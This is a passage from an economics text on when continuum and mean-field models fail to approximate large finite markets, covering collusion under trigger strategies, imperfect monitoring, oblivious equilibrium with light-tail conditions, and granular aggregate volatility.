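One way to check for several equilibria is to start the solver from several guesses, including extreme ones such as nobody adopting and everybody adopting. Moving only halfway from each guess to the result can help. In the upgrading game with cost $a^2/2$, where full steps never settle, a half step goes straight to the equilibrium. Another check is to change an equilibrium slightly after finding it and run the loop again. In the bank game, a change from 0.50 to 0.49 sends the loop to zero, which correctly identifies 0.50 as the equilibrium that finite games don't approach. A root-finding method such as Newton's may settle on this equilibrium without warning.

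However, an equilibrium that is stable in the loop may not be one that the finite game approaches. In the game with two standards, the loop returns to the equilibrium with 23 percent of firms on A, but the finite game never approaches it from a 55 percent start. The analyst can discover this by solving a small finite version, which is often easier than it sounds. With two states and identical firms, there is one equilibrium equation for each possible number of rivals on A, so a game with 100 firms has only 100 equations.

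A modeler should solve the small version for several values of $N$, both odd and even, and look at the whole distribution of outcomes as well as the average. In the bank example with two possible signals, the average share that leaves is about 75 percent in the equilibrium with the fewest departures, but outcomes cluster around 50 and 100 percent. If there are two clusters, a forecast should give both, with their probabilities.

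The last check is to shift the distribution near each threshold in the model, once by $1/N$ to represent a single firm and once by the standard deviation of sampling noise, and then recompute the firms' decisions. If the share that enters, exits or defaults changes by about as much as the shift or less, the threshold is probably harmless. In Campi and Fischer's counterexample, a shift of $1/N$ in the average label reduces the share that leaves early from one half to zero.

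## Checking whether firms can detect and punish a rival

A market can have several equilibria even when no firm punishes another, and threats of punishment can add many more when firms compete repeatedly. Firms can keep the price high by threatening to stop colluding as soon as anyone cheats. Such collusion disappears in a continuum model because a single firm's deviation goes unnoticed. Whether it also disappears in a large real market depends on how patient the firms are and what they can observe.

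### How patient the firms must be

The simplest threat is a *trigger strategy*. All firms share the monopoly profit until someone deviates, and from then on they play the one-period equilibrium forever. Let $\pi^c$ be a firm's profit per period under collusion, $\pi^d$ its profit in the period when it cheats and $\pi^n$ its profit in the one-period equilibrium. With discount factor $\beta$, cheating does not pay if

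$$\frac{\pi^c}{1-\beta}\ge \pi^d+\frac{\beta\,\pi^n}{1-\beta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta\ge\frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^n}.$$

Suppose first that firms with the same constant unit cost set prices for an identical good, and let $M$ be the monopoly profit, of which each firm gets $M/N$. A firm that undercuts by a cent earns almost all of $M$ once, then nothing, because the price falls to cost. The condition is therefore $\beta\ge 1-1/N$.

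For Cournot firms with price $a-b\sum_j q_j$ and unit cost $c$, write $A=(a-c)^2/b$. Then

$$\pi^c=\frac{A}{4N},\qquad \pi^d=\frac{A(N+1)^2}{16N^2},\qquad \pi^n=\frac{A}{(N+1)^2}.$$

The middle expression is the profit from the best reply to $N-1$ rivals who each produce a share $1/N$ of the monopoly output. Substituting and cancelling a common factor of $(N-1)^2$ leaves

$$\beta\ge\frac{(N+1)^2}{N^2+6N+1}.$$

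| Firms | Price-setting | Cournot, constant cost | Cournot, rising marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

These are the thresholds for the full monopoly price. Price-setting firms below their threshold can't use trigger strategies to sustain any price above cost, because undercutting multiplies a firm's profit by $N$ at every such price. Cournot firms below theirs can still sustain a smaller markup. In Example A, where $a-c$ is \$10, trigger strategies with $\beta=0.9$ can sustain a markup of \$2.66 with 100 firms, compared with \$5 for a monopoly and 10 cents in the one-period equilibrium. With 1,000 firms they can sustain 36 cents. In a large industry the highest sustainable markup is about $(1+3\beta)/(1-\beta)$ times the one-period markup, which is 37 times at $\beta=0.9$. It goes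 to zero as the number of firms grows, but a continuum model that sets it to zero could be badly wrong for 100 firms.

The order of the limits matters for the same reason. If $N$ is fixed and $\beta$ goes to one, the monopoly price becomes an equilibrium in an industry of any size. This follows from the *folk theorem*, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to some one-period equilibrium. But the markup in this example vanishes if $N$ goes to infinity with $\beta$ fixed, however patient the firms are. Since both values are fixed in a real industry, the useful number is their combination $(1-\beta)N$. Price-setting firms can collude if $(1-\beta)N$ is at most 1, and Cournot firms with constant costs can if it is below roughly 4.

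The last column of the table shows that patience need not be the obstacle at all. With constant costs, a cheat can expand enormously: among 100 firms in Example A, its best output is 252.5 units while each rival makes 5. Now let marginal cost be $c+kq$ and let demand grow with the number of firms. As $N$ grows, the threshold tends to

$$\frac{(b+k)^2}{2(b+k)^2-b^2},$$

which is $4/7$ when $k=b$, as in the table. With $\beta=0.6$, the monopoly price is then an equilibrium for every finite number of firms, but not in the continuum. This agrees with a general result on repeated Cournot competition in *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984). The folk theorem survives in the limit if and only if demand grows as fast as the number of firms and the Cournot price stays strictly below the highest level that marginal cost can reach. Constant costs violate the second condition. For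 a class of markets with differentiated products, *Dynamic Behaviour in Large Markets for Differentiated Products* (1987) likewise finds that one-period equilibria, where they exist, converge to competition, while dynamic equilibria need not.

### Cooperation that survives any number of firms

*Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) gives a discrete-time example of the same discontinuity in mean-field games. Each firm earns 2 per period if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, and a lone defector in a large group earns almost 3. The firms defect for $k$ rounds and then cooperate, but if anyone departs from this pattern, they all defect forever. A lone defector gains just under 1 once and then loses 1 in every later period, so the threat deters defection for every $N$ if the discount factor $\beta$ is at least one half. Each $k$ gives a different equilibrium, with a discounted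 average payoff of $1+\beta^k$. In the continuum, nobody responds to a lone defector, so a firm that always defects would earn $1+2\beta^k$ against this pattern. The only equilibrium there is permanent defection, with a payoff of 1.

In the continuous-time version, each firm gets a chance to change its choice at random moments, on average once per unit of time. If shares $m_C$ and $m_D$ of the firms cooperate and defect, a cooperator pays a cost of $m_C+3m_D$ per unit of time and a defector pays $2m_D$. Defecting always saves exactly 1. Consider the rule "cooperate if all firms are now cooperating, and otherwise defect". With a discount rate of $r$, a firm that follows it pays $1/r$ in total. If a firm defects, its rivals switch as their turns come, so that after time $t$ a share of about $1-e^{-t}$ is defecting. The defector pays about

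$$\int_0^\infty 2(1-e^{-t})\,e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{2}{r(1+r)},$$

which exceeds $1/r$ whenever $r$ is below one. At $r=0.1$, defecting costs 18.2 and cooperating costs 10.

A known final date would undo this threat, since every firm would defect in the last period and therefore in each earlier one. Doncel and colleagues therefore add a third action that is worse for everybody but is a one-period equilibrium if all firms choose it. The firms cooperate early and defect later, and they switch to the third action if anyone deviates early. The threat remains credible until the last date, and the firms do better than in either equilibrium of the continuum model.

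### What Markov strategies exclude

In a repeated Cournot game without investment, no state carries over from one period to the next. Firms using Markov strategies therefore play a one-period equilibrium every period and cannot use trigger strategies.

But the rule in the continuous-time example is itself a Markov strategy, because it depends only on how many firms are cooperating now. A defector's choice stays in place until its next turn, and meanwhile it is part of the current state. A posted price that firms seldom change, a long contract or a new plant could play the same role. Restricting attention to Markov strategies therefore excludes punishment for actions that have left no mark on the state, and allows it for those that have. (To be Markov perfect, the rule needs a small repair. A lone defector who happens to get the next turn would rather go back to cooperating, and the rule forbids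 it. If each firm checks only whether all the *other* firms cooperate, the problem goes away for large $N$.)

Doncel and colleagues prove convergence for a narrower class, *local* strategies, which depend only on the date and the firm's own state. As $N$ grows, any limit of equilibria in local strategies is a mean-field equilibrium, whether those equilibria are exact or have an error that goes to zero. This makes sense because firms that follow local strategies can't respond to a deviation, but the result is of little use for a market whose firms watch one another.

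The punishing rule works only if rivals' reactions jump when one firm defects. The share of cooperators then drops from 1 to $1-1/N$, and every rival changes its planned action. If reactions varied smoothly with the share, a single firm could change them only slightly. Noise in what firms observe smooths their reactions.

### Noise in what firms observe

Suppose each cooperating firm mistakenly appears to defect in 1 percent of periods. Among 100 firms, all appear to cooperate in 37 percent of periods, and among 1,000 firms in 0.004 percent. A rule that punishes any apparent defection would then trigger punishment almost immediately.

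The same difficulty arises when firms observe only the price. In the Cournot market with rising costs, let $a=20$, $c=10$ and $b=k=1$. Each of 100 colluding firms makes 3.33 units, and the price is \$16.67. A firm that cheats raises its output to 6.57 units, which lowers the price by 3 cents. If random changes in demand have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 cents, no test based on the price can make punishment more than 2.6 percentage points likelier when a firm cheats. Cheating earns the firm an extra \$5.34 immediately, and a return to the one-period equilibrium costs it \$4.04 per period. To deter cheating, $\beta$ must be at least 0.98, compared with 0.57 when firms see one another's output. With 1,000 firms, it must be at least 0.998. The 0.98 and 0.998 figures are too low because they ignore punishments triggered by random falls in demand when no firm has cheated.

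*Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (Green 1982, first published in 1980) proved the general result that firms in a market with many participants are not visible enough to sustain collusion unless they have extraordinarily precise information. Green, and later Sabourian (1990), assumed that the distribution of signals varies continuously with the distribution of actions, so one firm in a thousand has little effect on what the others see. For a fixed discount factor, play approaches a one-period equilibrium as $N$ grows.

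*When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that the gap between finite and continuum models closes if the noise in the aggregate does not disappear too rapidly as players are added. Suppose one firm's influence on the average is of order $1/N$ and the noise from firms' independent mistakes is of order $1/\sqrt N$. One firm then shifts the average by about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation with 100 firms, and by about a hundredth with 10,000. If the noise instead shrank as $1/N^2$, a deviation would be easier to detect in a larger market.

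The results above concern aggregates, but Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, let one large player observe each of many small players separately, with noise. The equilibria still converge to those of the continuum if the number of actions open to the large player stays bounded as the number of small players grows. The theorem applies, for example, to a manufacturer that can only raise or lower a single wholesale price for all its retailers. If the manufacturer can set separate terms for each retailer, the number of its possible actions grows with the number of retailers, and the theorem no longer applies.

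Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky reached similar conclusions by measuring *influence*, the effect of one player's choice on the expected value of a collective outcome. When randomness is independent across players, average influence goes to zero as players are added. If 101 people vote by tossing a coin, each has an 8 percent chance of deciding the majority, and with 10,001 voters the chance is 0.8 percent. A price war is also a collective outcome, so few firms can expect their own choice to trigger one.

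Pai, Roth and Ullman, in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014), show that play must be close to a one-period equilibrium in every period if signals are *differentially private*, which means that one player's action can change the probability of any signal only by a small proportion. When players observe signals privately, this may be a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' random choices are linked.

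Noise also restores the continuum prediction when choices are irreversible. *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) studies a model in which new agents replace old ones at random and decide once whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs $c$ per unit of time, and everyone receives a benefit equal to the share of contributors. If entrants see that share exactly and $c<1/(2+r)$, there is an equilibrium for every large $N$ in which all contribute, because entrants would stop contributing as soon as they saw a free rider. But if each entrant sees only a random sample of, for example, ten agents, nobody contributes once $N$ is large enough. A lone free rider among 1,000 agents appears in only about 1 percent of such samples. The order of limits matters again, because for a fixed $N$, precise enough observation can restore the punishment.

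### Patience, numbers and information together

Most of these theorems hold patience fixed while $N$ grows, so they can't say what happens among 500 very patient firms. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, let patience, numbers and information vary together. They measure information by *channel capacity* $C$, the most that a period's signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about what all the firms did. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of different signals that might appear. If each firm's outcome contains some independent noise, then in every equilibrium

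$$\text{average one-period deviation gain}\;\le\; K\,\bar u\,\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{C}{N}},$$

where $\bar u$ is the range of one-period payoffs and $K$ depends only on the noise. When $(1-\beta)N/C$ is large, firms must therefore play almost as if there were no future. In the other direction, when $(1-\beta)N\log N/C$ is small, a folk theorem holds if the signal comes from random audits of individual firms. The two conditions differ only by the factor $\log N$, which is 4.6 for 100 firms and 9.2 for 10,000.

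The square root comes from a bound in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023). Suppose a firm's record is reviewed every $T$ periods. The review matters to the firm today only if $T$ is at most of order $1/(1-\beta)$. The noise in the record grows as $\sqrt T$, so a single action changes the result of the review with a probability of order $1/\sqrt T$.

The bound is loose for a particular market, but it is useful for showing which quantities to compare. If each firm's outcome is the reverse of what it intended 10 percent of the time, $K$ is about 11. If also $\beta=0.95$ and the signal takes only two values, the bound is uninformative for markets with fewer than about 1,700 firms, because no gain can exceed $\bar u$.

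A noisy market price has a channel capacity that stays bounded as firms are added, so patience must rise in proportion to $N$. If there is a separate record for each firm, as in the seller ratings of an online marketplace, $C$ grows with $N$ and the number of firms cancels out. Audits show why. Suppose cheating gains a firm $g$, an audit catches it with probability $q$, and a firm that is caught loses $L$ in every later period. The threat works if

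$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,q\,L\ge g,$$

and $N$ does not appear.

Punishing everyone at once works far less well. Suppose each firm's outcome looks good with probability 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.1 if it cheats, and a price war starts when too few outcomes look good. If the threshold is low, one firm's cheating is unlikely to trigger a war, but a high threshold causes wars when nobody has cheated. If cheating gains a firm a quarter of the payoff range, the normal approximation in Sugaya and Wolitzky's paper implies that the discount factor $\beta$ must be at least 0.47 with 100 firms and 0.98 with 1,000. With 10,000 firms, $1/(1-\beta)$ must be around $10^{13}$, so at an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the firms would have to interact more than 10,000 times a second. More generally, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective punishment requires $1/(1-\beta)$ to grow almost exponentially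 with $N$.

Their theorem matches how at least one very large cartel operates. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which has government approval, organises more than 7,000 producers who account for over 90 percent of Canadian output. It monitors each member's sales. Producers who break the rules face searches, impounded syrup and fines, and can eventually lose their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that members do not seem to comply out of fear of a price war.

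Even perfect monitoring may not be enough if firms doubt that all their rivals are colluding. In Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, some unknown number of firms always produce the one-period Cournot output, perhaps because they don't realise that a cartel exists. A member can imitate them, and the others can't tell whether they are seeing 20 such firms or 19 and an impostor. Industry profit then goes to zero as $N$ grows, however patient the firms are. It may do so slowly. If each firm independently has the same probability of being this type and the expected number is $\bar n$, the paper's inequality implies that in a large market the average markup is at most about

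$$(a-c)\,(2\pi\bar n)^{-1/4}.$$

In Example A this is \$2 when $\bar n$ is 100, which is still two fifths of the monopoly markup. A later paper, *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), shows that cooperation can fail for a similar reason even when the group can reward and punish individuals.

### What to look for in a market

The first thing to check is how soon rivals can respond to a deviation, since this sets the length of a period. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, trigger strategies can support the monopoly price among at most 21 price-setting firms if rivals take a year to respond. The limit rises to 246 firms if they take a month and to about 7,500 if they take a day. For Cournot firms with constant costs, the limit is 77 with a delay of a year and about 980 with a delay of a month. All these limits assume that rivals detect every deviation with certainty.

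The analyst should next check what the public information reveals. A published average price contains about as much information in a market of 5,000 firms as in a market of 50, so the analyst should compare the effect of one firm's best deviation with the ordinary variation in that price. In the Cournot example with rising costs, the effect was 3 cents and the ordinary variation was 50 cents. A public list of each firm's prices and tender results that name the winner are much more useful to a cartel, because rivals can trace a deviation to the firm responsible. Secret discounts make both kinds of information less useful. The analyst should also check whether the firms can act on what they learn. An association that can fine a member or cut off its supplies doesn't need to threaten a price war.

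When firms can respond quickly, trace a deviation to the rival responsible and punish that rival individually, a large number of firms is weak evidence for the continuum prediction. It then helps to compare the observed markup with the one-period equilibrium. If the estimated markup among 100 firms in Example A is \$2 instead of 10 cents, a small correction for finite $N$ won't explain the difference, and the analyst should reconsider the demand and cost estimates or model the repeated game.

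## Checking whether the shocks and sizes of single firms average out

Even if firms can't detect or punish a deviation, a continuum model of a large market may still be wrong, because it assumes that firms' good and bad years cancel out. They may not if one firm is very large, if a recession hits every firm at once, or if each firm competes only with its neighbours.

### Oblivious equilibrium

Weintraub and colleagues study the cancellation in their quality-ladder model, this time with entry and exit. In each period, every active firm receives a private offer $\phi$ for its assets and leaves the industry if the offer exceeds a cutoff. New firms pay $\kappa$ to enter and start the next period at quality $x^e$. The number of entrants has a Poisson distribution whose mean is the entry rate $\lambda$.

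A firm with an *oblivious* strategy $\alpha$ chooses its investment and its exit cutoff by looking only at its own quality. If all firms use $\alpha$, the average number of firms at quality $x$ settles at

$$\tilde s(x)=\lambda\sum_{k\ge0}P^k_\alpha(x^e,x),$$

where $P^k_\alpha(x^e,x)$ is the probability that a firm is still active, and at quality $x$, $k$ periods after it starts. The sum is the expected time that a firm spends at $x$. If five firms enter each year and an entrant spends an average of four years at level 1, then level 1 holds 20 firms on average. The actual number has a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is about 4.5.

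Each firm acts as if its rivals were always at this average. Its value from using strategy $b$ while the others use $\alpha$ is then

$$\tilde V(x;b,\alpha,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau}\beta^t\big(\pi(x_t,\tilde s)-d\,a_t\big)+\beta^{\tau}\phi_\tau\,\Big|\,x_0=x\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is the date of exit. The pair $(\alpha,\lambda)$ is an oblivious equilibrium if

$$\sup_b\tilde V(x;b,\alpha,\lambda)=\tilde V(x;\alpha,\alpha,\lambda)\ \text{ for all }x,\qquad \beta\,\tilde V(x^e;\alpha,\alpha,\lambda)\le\kappa,$$

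with equality in the second condition whenever $\lambda$ is positive. In words, no firm can do better against the average industry, and firms enter until a new one just recovers its entry cost.

An oblivious equilibrium is closer to the finite game than a stationary mean-field equilibrium is. The profit function $\pi$ still describes a market with finitely many firms, so a firm with 10 percent of sales accounts for that share when it sets its price. The firm ignores only the industry's fluctuations and its rivals' future reactions. Because no firm responds to its rivals' positions, this equilibrium can't represent collusion. Weintraub and colleagues suggest viewing it as a way to select the noncollusive Markov perfect equilibria.

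### Why many firms are not enough

Let $M$ be the number of customers, and let $(\alpha_M,\lambda_M)$ be an oblivious equilibrium of the market of that size. The main theorem of Weintraub and colleagues gives conditions under which, for every quality level $x$,

$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_b V_M(x,s;b,\alpha_M,\lambda_M)-V_M(x,s;\alpha_M,\alpha_M,\lambda_M)\Big]=0.$$

Here $V_M$ is the firm's true expected value, and the expectation is over the states $s$ that the industry visits in the long run. The deviating firm may track every rival. The theorem implies that the gain from deviating vanishes on average, although it may remain large in states that almost never occur. Free entry keeps the value of a new firm at $\kappa/\beta$ in markets of every size, so the gain also vanishes relative to that value. In Cournot Example A, the relative gain did not vanish, because each firm's profit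 vanished too.

It may seem enough for the number of firms to grow with the market. But if one of them is like Microsoft in the software industry, a strategy that ignores its position will perform poorly however many small firms there are. The theorem therefore also restricts the distribution of firm sizes. Let $f(x)$ be the fraction of firms at level $x$ and $n$ the number of firms, and define

$$g(x)=\sup_{M,\,y,\,f,\,n}\left|\frac{\partial\ln\pi_M(y,f,n)}{\partial f(x)}\right|.$$

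This is the largest proportional effect that firms at level $x$ can have on anyone's profit. If $g(x)=5$, one percentage point more firms at level $x$ changes a rival's profit by at most about 5 percent. Now pick a firm at random from the market of size $M$ and call its quality $\tilde x_M$. The *light-tail condition* requires $g(x)$ to be finite for every $x$ and, for every $\varepsilon>0$, a level $z$ such that

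$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(\tilde x_M)\,\mathbf 1\{\tilde x_M>z\}\big]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }M.$$

The share of firms above $z$, multiplied by their influence, must be small. The same $z$ has to work for every market size, which rules out a market where the top firms become more dominant as it grows. For example, if one firm in every thousand has an influence of 1,000, those firms contribute 1 to the expectation. If the top firms' influence grows without limit as $M$ increases, while their contribution stays at 1, no fixed $z$ can make the contribution from firms above it small for every $M$.

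The proof first shows that the number of firms grows at least in proportion to the market. If it grew more slowly, profits would rise without limit and more firms would enter. The next step measures the gap between the actual distribution $f$ and the expected one $\tilde f$ by

$$\|f-\tilde f\|_g=\sum_x g(x)\,|f(x)-\tilde f(x)| .$$

The weights matter because a small error in a share can have a large effect. If $g(x)=1{,}000$, an error of 0.001 in the share of firms at $x$ could change a rival's profit by a factor of up to 2.7.

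The proof then splits the sum at $z$. There are finitely many levels up to $z$, so the sampling noise in their shares and this part of the gap both go to zero. The light-tail condition keeps the part above $z$ small. Since the logarithm of profit changes by at most $\|f-\tilde f\|_g$, actual profits are close to the ones firms expect. The argument used for mean-field strategies then bounds the deviation gain by a discounted sum of profit errors.

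In *Oblivious Equilibrium for Large-Scale Stochastic Games with Unbounded Costs*, Adlakha, Johari and colleagues extend the result to games with arbitrarily large costs, such as quadratic costs. They also require $g^2$ to have a light tail. If $g(x)=x$ and the share of firms with quality above $x$ falls as $x^{-\zeta}$ (a power law), then $\zeta$ must exceed 2 instead of 1.

### Checking the condition in a logit market

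In a logit market, each customer buys the product with the highest utility, which depends on quality, price and a random personal taste. Weintraub and colleagues let a firm's quality level $x$ add $\theta_1\ln(x+1)$ to utility. At equal prices, a firm's sales are then proportional to $(1+x)^{\theta_1}$, which we call its attraction. A firm at level 99 sells 100 times as much as a firm at level 0 if $\theta_1=1$, and ten times as much if $\theta_1=0.5$.

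We can find $g$ by holding prices fixed and calculating how rivals affect the logarithm of a firm's profit. Rivals affect it through the total attraction of all products, so adding one percentage point of firms at level $x$ changes log profit in proportion to those firms' attraction relative to the average. This effect is largest when the average rival is at level 0, where it is at most $(1+x)^{\theta_1}$. Weintraub and colleagues show that $g$ still grows as $x^{\theta_1}$ when prices adjust.

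The light-tail condition is therefore a condition on average attraction. Log-normal distributions with bounded parameters satisfy it, even though they can include some very large firms. A Pareto distribution with exponent $\zeta$ satisfies it only if $\zeta>\theta_1$. Weintraub and colleagues give a Pareto law for quality with exponent one as an example that fails, but it fails only if $\theta_1$ is at least one. With $\theta_1=0.5$, average attraction is finite and the condition holds. A Pareto law with exponent one for *sales* always fails, because sales are proportional to attraction.

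An analyst should check the distribution of sales instead of a technical measure of quality. If consumers care little about quality, a firm may be far ahead of its rivals technically without being much larger.

### The link to models with infinitely many firms

Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2011), in *Industry dynamics*, connect the finite model to the continuum models in Hopenhayn's tradition. They count firms per customer and let the market grow, so the limiting profit is

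$$\pi_\infty(x,s)=\lim_{M\to\infty}\pi_M(x,Ms).$$

A stationary equilibrium of the infinite model satisfies the same conditions as an oblivious equilibrium, with $\pi_\infty$ in place of $\pi_M$. If the stationary equilibrium has a light tail, its strategy is nearly optimal in large finite markets. Under slightly stronger conditions, the oblivious equilibria of the finite markets also converge to a stationary equilibrium, so an analyst can use either if the market is large enough.

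The same paper constructs a heavy-tailed equilibrium for which the approximation fails. A firm that stays in the industry always moves up one quality level, and a firm at level $x$ stays with probability $(x/(x+1))^2$. If firms start at level 1, a quarter of them reach level 2 and a ninth reach level 3, so the share at level $x$ is proportional to $1/x^2$. The mean of this distribution is infinite. In a sample of $N$ firms, average quality is around $0.6\ln N$, but it still varies from sample to sample when $N$ is large. The highest-quality firm is typically at a level of about $0.6N$, so it alone adds about 0.6 to the average however large $N$ is.

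In this example, firms earn a bonus when average quality is close to a benchmark. In the infinite model the bonus is zero, so firms choose when to exit without expecting one. But in finite markets average quality keeps fluctuating near the benchmark, so the expected bonus never goes to zero. A firm that watches the industry would therefore stay longer than it would in the infinite model. The profit function is artificial, but the failure to average out would occur with any profit function that depends on average quality.

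For the logit market, however, Weintraub and colleagues show that any stationary equilibrium with entry has a light tail. A firm's profit in the infinite model is proportional to its attraction divided by the total attraction per customer. If that total were infinite, every firm would earn zero and nobody would pay to enter. The same reasoning covers the standard model of monopolistic competition, where many firms each sell their own variety of a product. In both models, an analyst who finds an equilibrium with entry therefore doesn't need to check for a light tail, but such an equilibrium may not exist.

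### When the model itself guarantees a light tail

The light-tail condition concerns the equilibrium, so an analyst can check it only after solving the model. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2011), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, give conditions on the model itself that guarantee that a stationary equilibrium exists and that it approximates large finite games. Their models have a fixed number of firms, without entry or exit. The conditions require decreasing returns to higher states, meaning roughly that large firms gain less from growing further.

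Take the logit market, and suppose that an investment of $a$ succeeds with probability $ka/(1+ka)$, while a product loses one quality level with probability $\delta$. The conditions hold if $\theta_1<1$. With $\theta_1=0.5$, moving from level 99 to level 100 adds only about an eighth as much profit as moving from level 0 to level 1. Investment therefore falls as quality rises, and once it is below

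$$\frac{\delta}{k(1-\delta)},$$

a firm's quality tends to fall. Very high levels are then rare. If $\theta_1$ is one or more, the gain from another level doesn't shrink. A firm may keep investing however large it is, so a stationary equilibrium may not exist.

Learning from rivals can undo this, because firms may then grow without investing. Adlakha and colleagues add a spillover from higher-quality rivals that is worth at most $\gamma$ units of a firm's own investment. Their result still holds if $\theta_1<1$ and $\gamma$ is below the threshold above. With $k=1$ and products that lose a level 10 percent of the time, that threshold is 0.11.

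In the learning-by-doing model, firms that produce more become more efficient, but firms also forget what they have learned. The result holds if experienced firms forget faster than they learn at every output up to an upper bound on the output that would maximize their current profit. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so if a model fails them, one has to check the equilibrium size distribution directly.

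### When large firms move the whole economy

Heavy tails are common in data on firm sizes. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, asks how much the independent shocks of individual firms can move a whole economy. Suppose each firm's output grows by a random percentage with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the shocks are independent. Total output then has a standard deviation of

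$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}=\sigma\sqrt{\text{HHI}},$$

where $s_i$ is firm $i$'s share of output. This is the usual $\sigma/\sqrt N$ with the effective number of firms in place of $N$.

Under Zipf's law, a power law with exponent one, the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third about a third, and so on. If the smallest of $N$ firms has size 1, the largest has size around $N$ and the total is about $N\ln N$. The largest firm's share is therefore about $1/\ln N$, and aggregate volatility falls at the same slow rate. With a million firms, $1/\ln N$ is about 0.07, whereas the usual rate, $1/\sqrt N$, gives 0.001. Gabaix also proves that volatility falls as $N^{-(1-1/\zeta)}$ for exponents $\zeta$ between 1 and 2. For exponents above 2, it falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

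The table's values include the constants and give aggregate volatility as a percentage of one firm's volatility. The $i$-th largest firm is set to its typical size, $(N/i)^{1/\zeta}$.

| Firms | Equal sizes | Power law, exponent 1.5 | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.64% | 8.9% |

Shocks to a million firms whose sizes follow Zipf's law average out only about as well as shocks to 126 equal-sized firms. If each firm's volatility is 12 percent a year, aggregate volatility is 1.1 percent, compared with 0.012 percent for a million equal-sized firms. These values are typical, but two economies with the same number of firms can have quite different volatilities under Zipf's law, because aggregate volatility depends heavily on the exact sizes of the few largest firms.

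Gabaix cites an estimate of the exponent from US Census data of 1.059, give or take 0.054. At exactly 1.059, average size is finite, so the distribution passes the light-tail test in the logit market, but so narrowly that the theorem is of little practical use. The share of total size in firms above $z$ times the minimum is $z^{-0.059}$, which drops to one half only when $z$ is about 127,000 and to 10 percent only when $z$ is around $10^{17}$, far beyond any real firm. An analyst should therefore check the largest firms' actual shares as well as whether a fitted distribution has a finite mean.

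For the United States in 2008, Gabaix calculates that the square root of the Herfindahl index, using each firm's sales as a share of GDP, is 5.3 percent. Multiplying this by a firm volatility of 12 percent gives an aggregate productivity volatility of 0.63 percent. Standard amplification mechanisms raise this to about 1.7 percent for GDP, which is the right order of magnitude for business cycles.

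Gabaix then measures the shocks directly. For each of the 100 largest firms, he subtracts a simple measure of common growth from the firm's own growth and weights the result by the firm's sales relative to GDP. The sum explains about a third of the variation in US GDP growth. Individual cases can be more extreme. He quotes an OECD estimate that Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth in 2000.

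*Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies* (Di Giovanni and Levchenko, 2012) extends the idea across countries, using a model with firm-specific shocks that is calibrated to the world's 50 largest economies. In the model, smaller countries have fewer firms and so are more volatile. This supports the mechanism, but a calibrated model is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of firms' shocks.

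The direct measurement subtracts average growth, but this removes a common shock only if all firms respond to it equally. If a change in the exchange rate affects large exporters more than other firms, the difference remains in the measure and looks like a set of independent shocks. Gabaix reports similar results with more detailed controls, but no set of controls can rule out every such shock. Two thirds of the variation also remains unexplained, so common shocks could still account for much of it.

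Another objection is that large firms may be less volatile than small ones because they sell more products in more places. Gabaix assumes that volatility doesn't depend on size, which he considers a good first approximation. If volatility instead fell by a tenth each time a firm doubled in size, a firm a million times larger than the smallest would be only 12 percent as volatile. Aggregate volatility under Zipf's law would fall roughly as $N^{-0.15}/\ln N$, which is faster than $1/\ln N$ but still much slower than $1/\sqrt N$. For a present-day market, the analyst can avoid this problem by measuring the volatility of the largest firms.

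A shock to a giant firm is much like a common shock to its small rivals, since it affects all of them and doesn't average out. The analyst can treat it as one, but a model that includes the giant's own strategic behaviour has to treat that firm as a separate player.

### Common shocks

The oblivious-equilibrium theorem assumes that shocks are independent across firms. In the upgrading game, suppose success earns a premium of $z-m$, where $m$ is the share of firms that upgrade and $z$ is 0.8 in a recession and 1.2 in a boom, with equal probability. If firms ignore $z$, they upgrade with probability one third, as before. A firm that observes $z$ can raise its payoff by 9 percent by upgrading with probability 0.23 in a recession and 0.43 in a boom. This gain is essentially the same with a thousand firms as with a million.

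If all firms respond to $z$, the continuum works again. The share that upgrades is $z/3$, or 0.27 in a recession and 0.4 in a boom. Once $z$ is known, the firms' luck is independent and averages out as usual. In a game with many periods, the mean-field equilibrium uses the distribution conditional on every common shock so far:

$$m_t=\text{Law}\big(x_t\mid z_0,z_1,\dots,z_t\big).$$

The current shock alone usually isn't enough to predict the state of the industry, which also depends on past shocks. A recession that follows a long boom begins with more capacity than one that follows another recession. Suppose average capacity follows $K_{t+1}=0.8K_t+z_t$ and the shocks are independent. If a firm remembers only the last three shocks, the standard deviation of its error in predicting $K_t$ is about half that of $K_t$ itself. With ten shocks, it falls to 11 percent. Adding firms doesn't reduce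 this error, because it comes from the earlier shocks that firms have forgotten.

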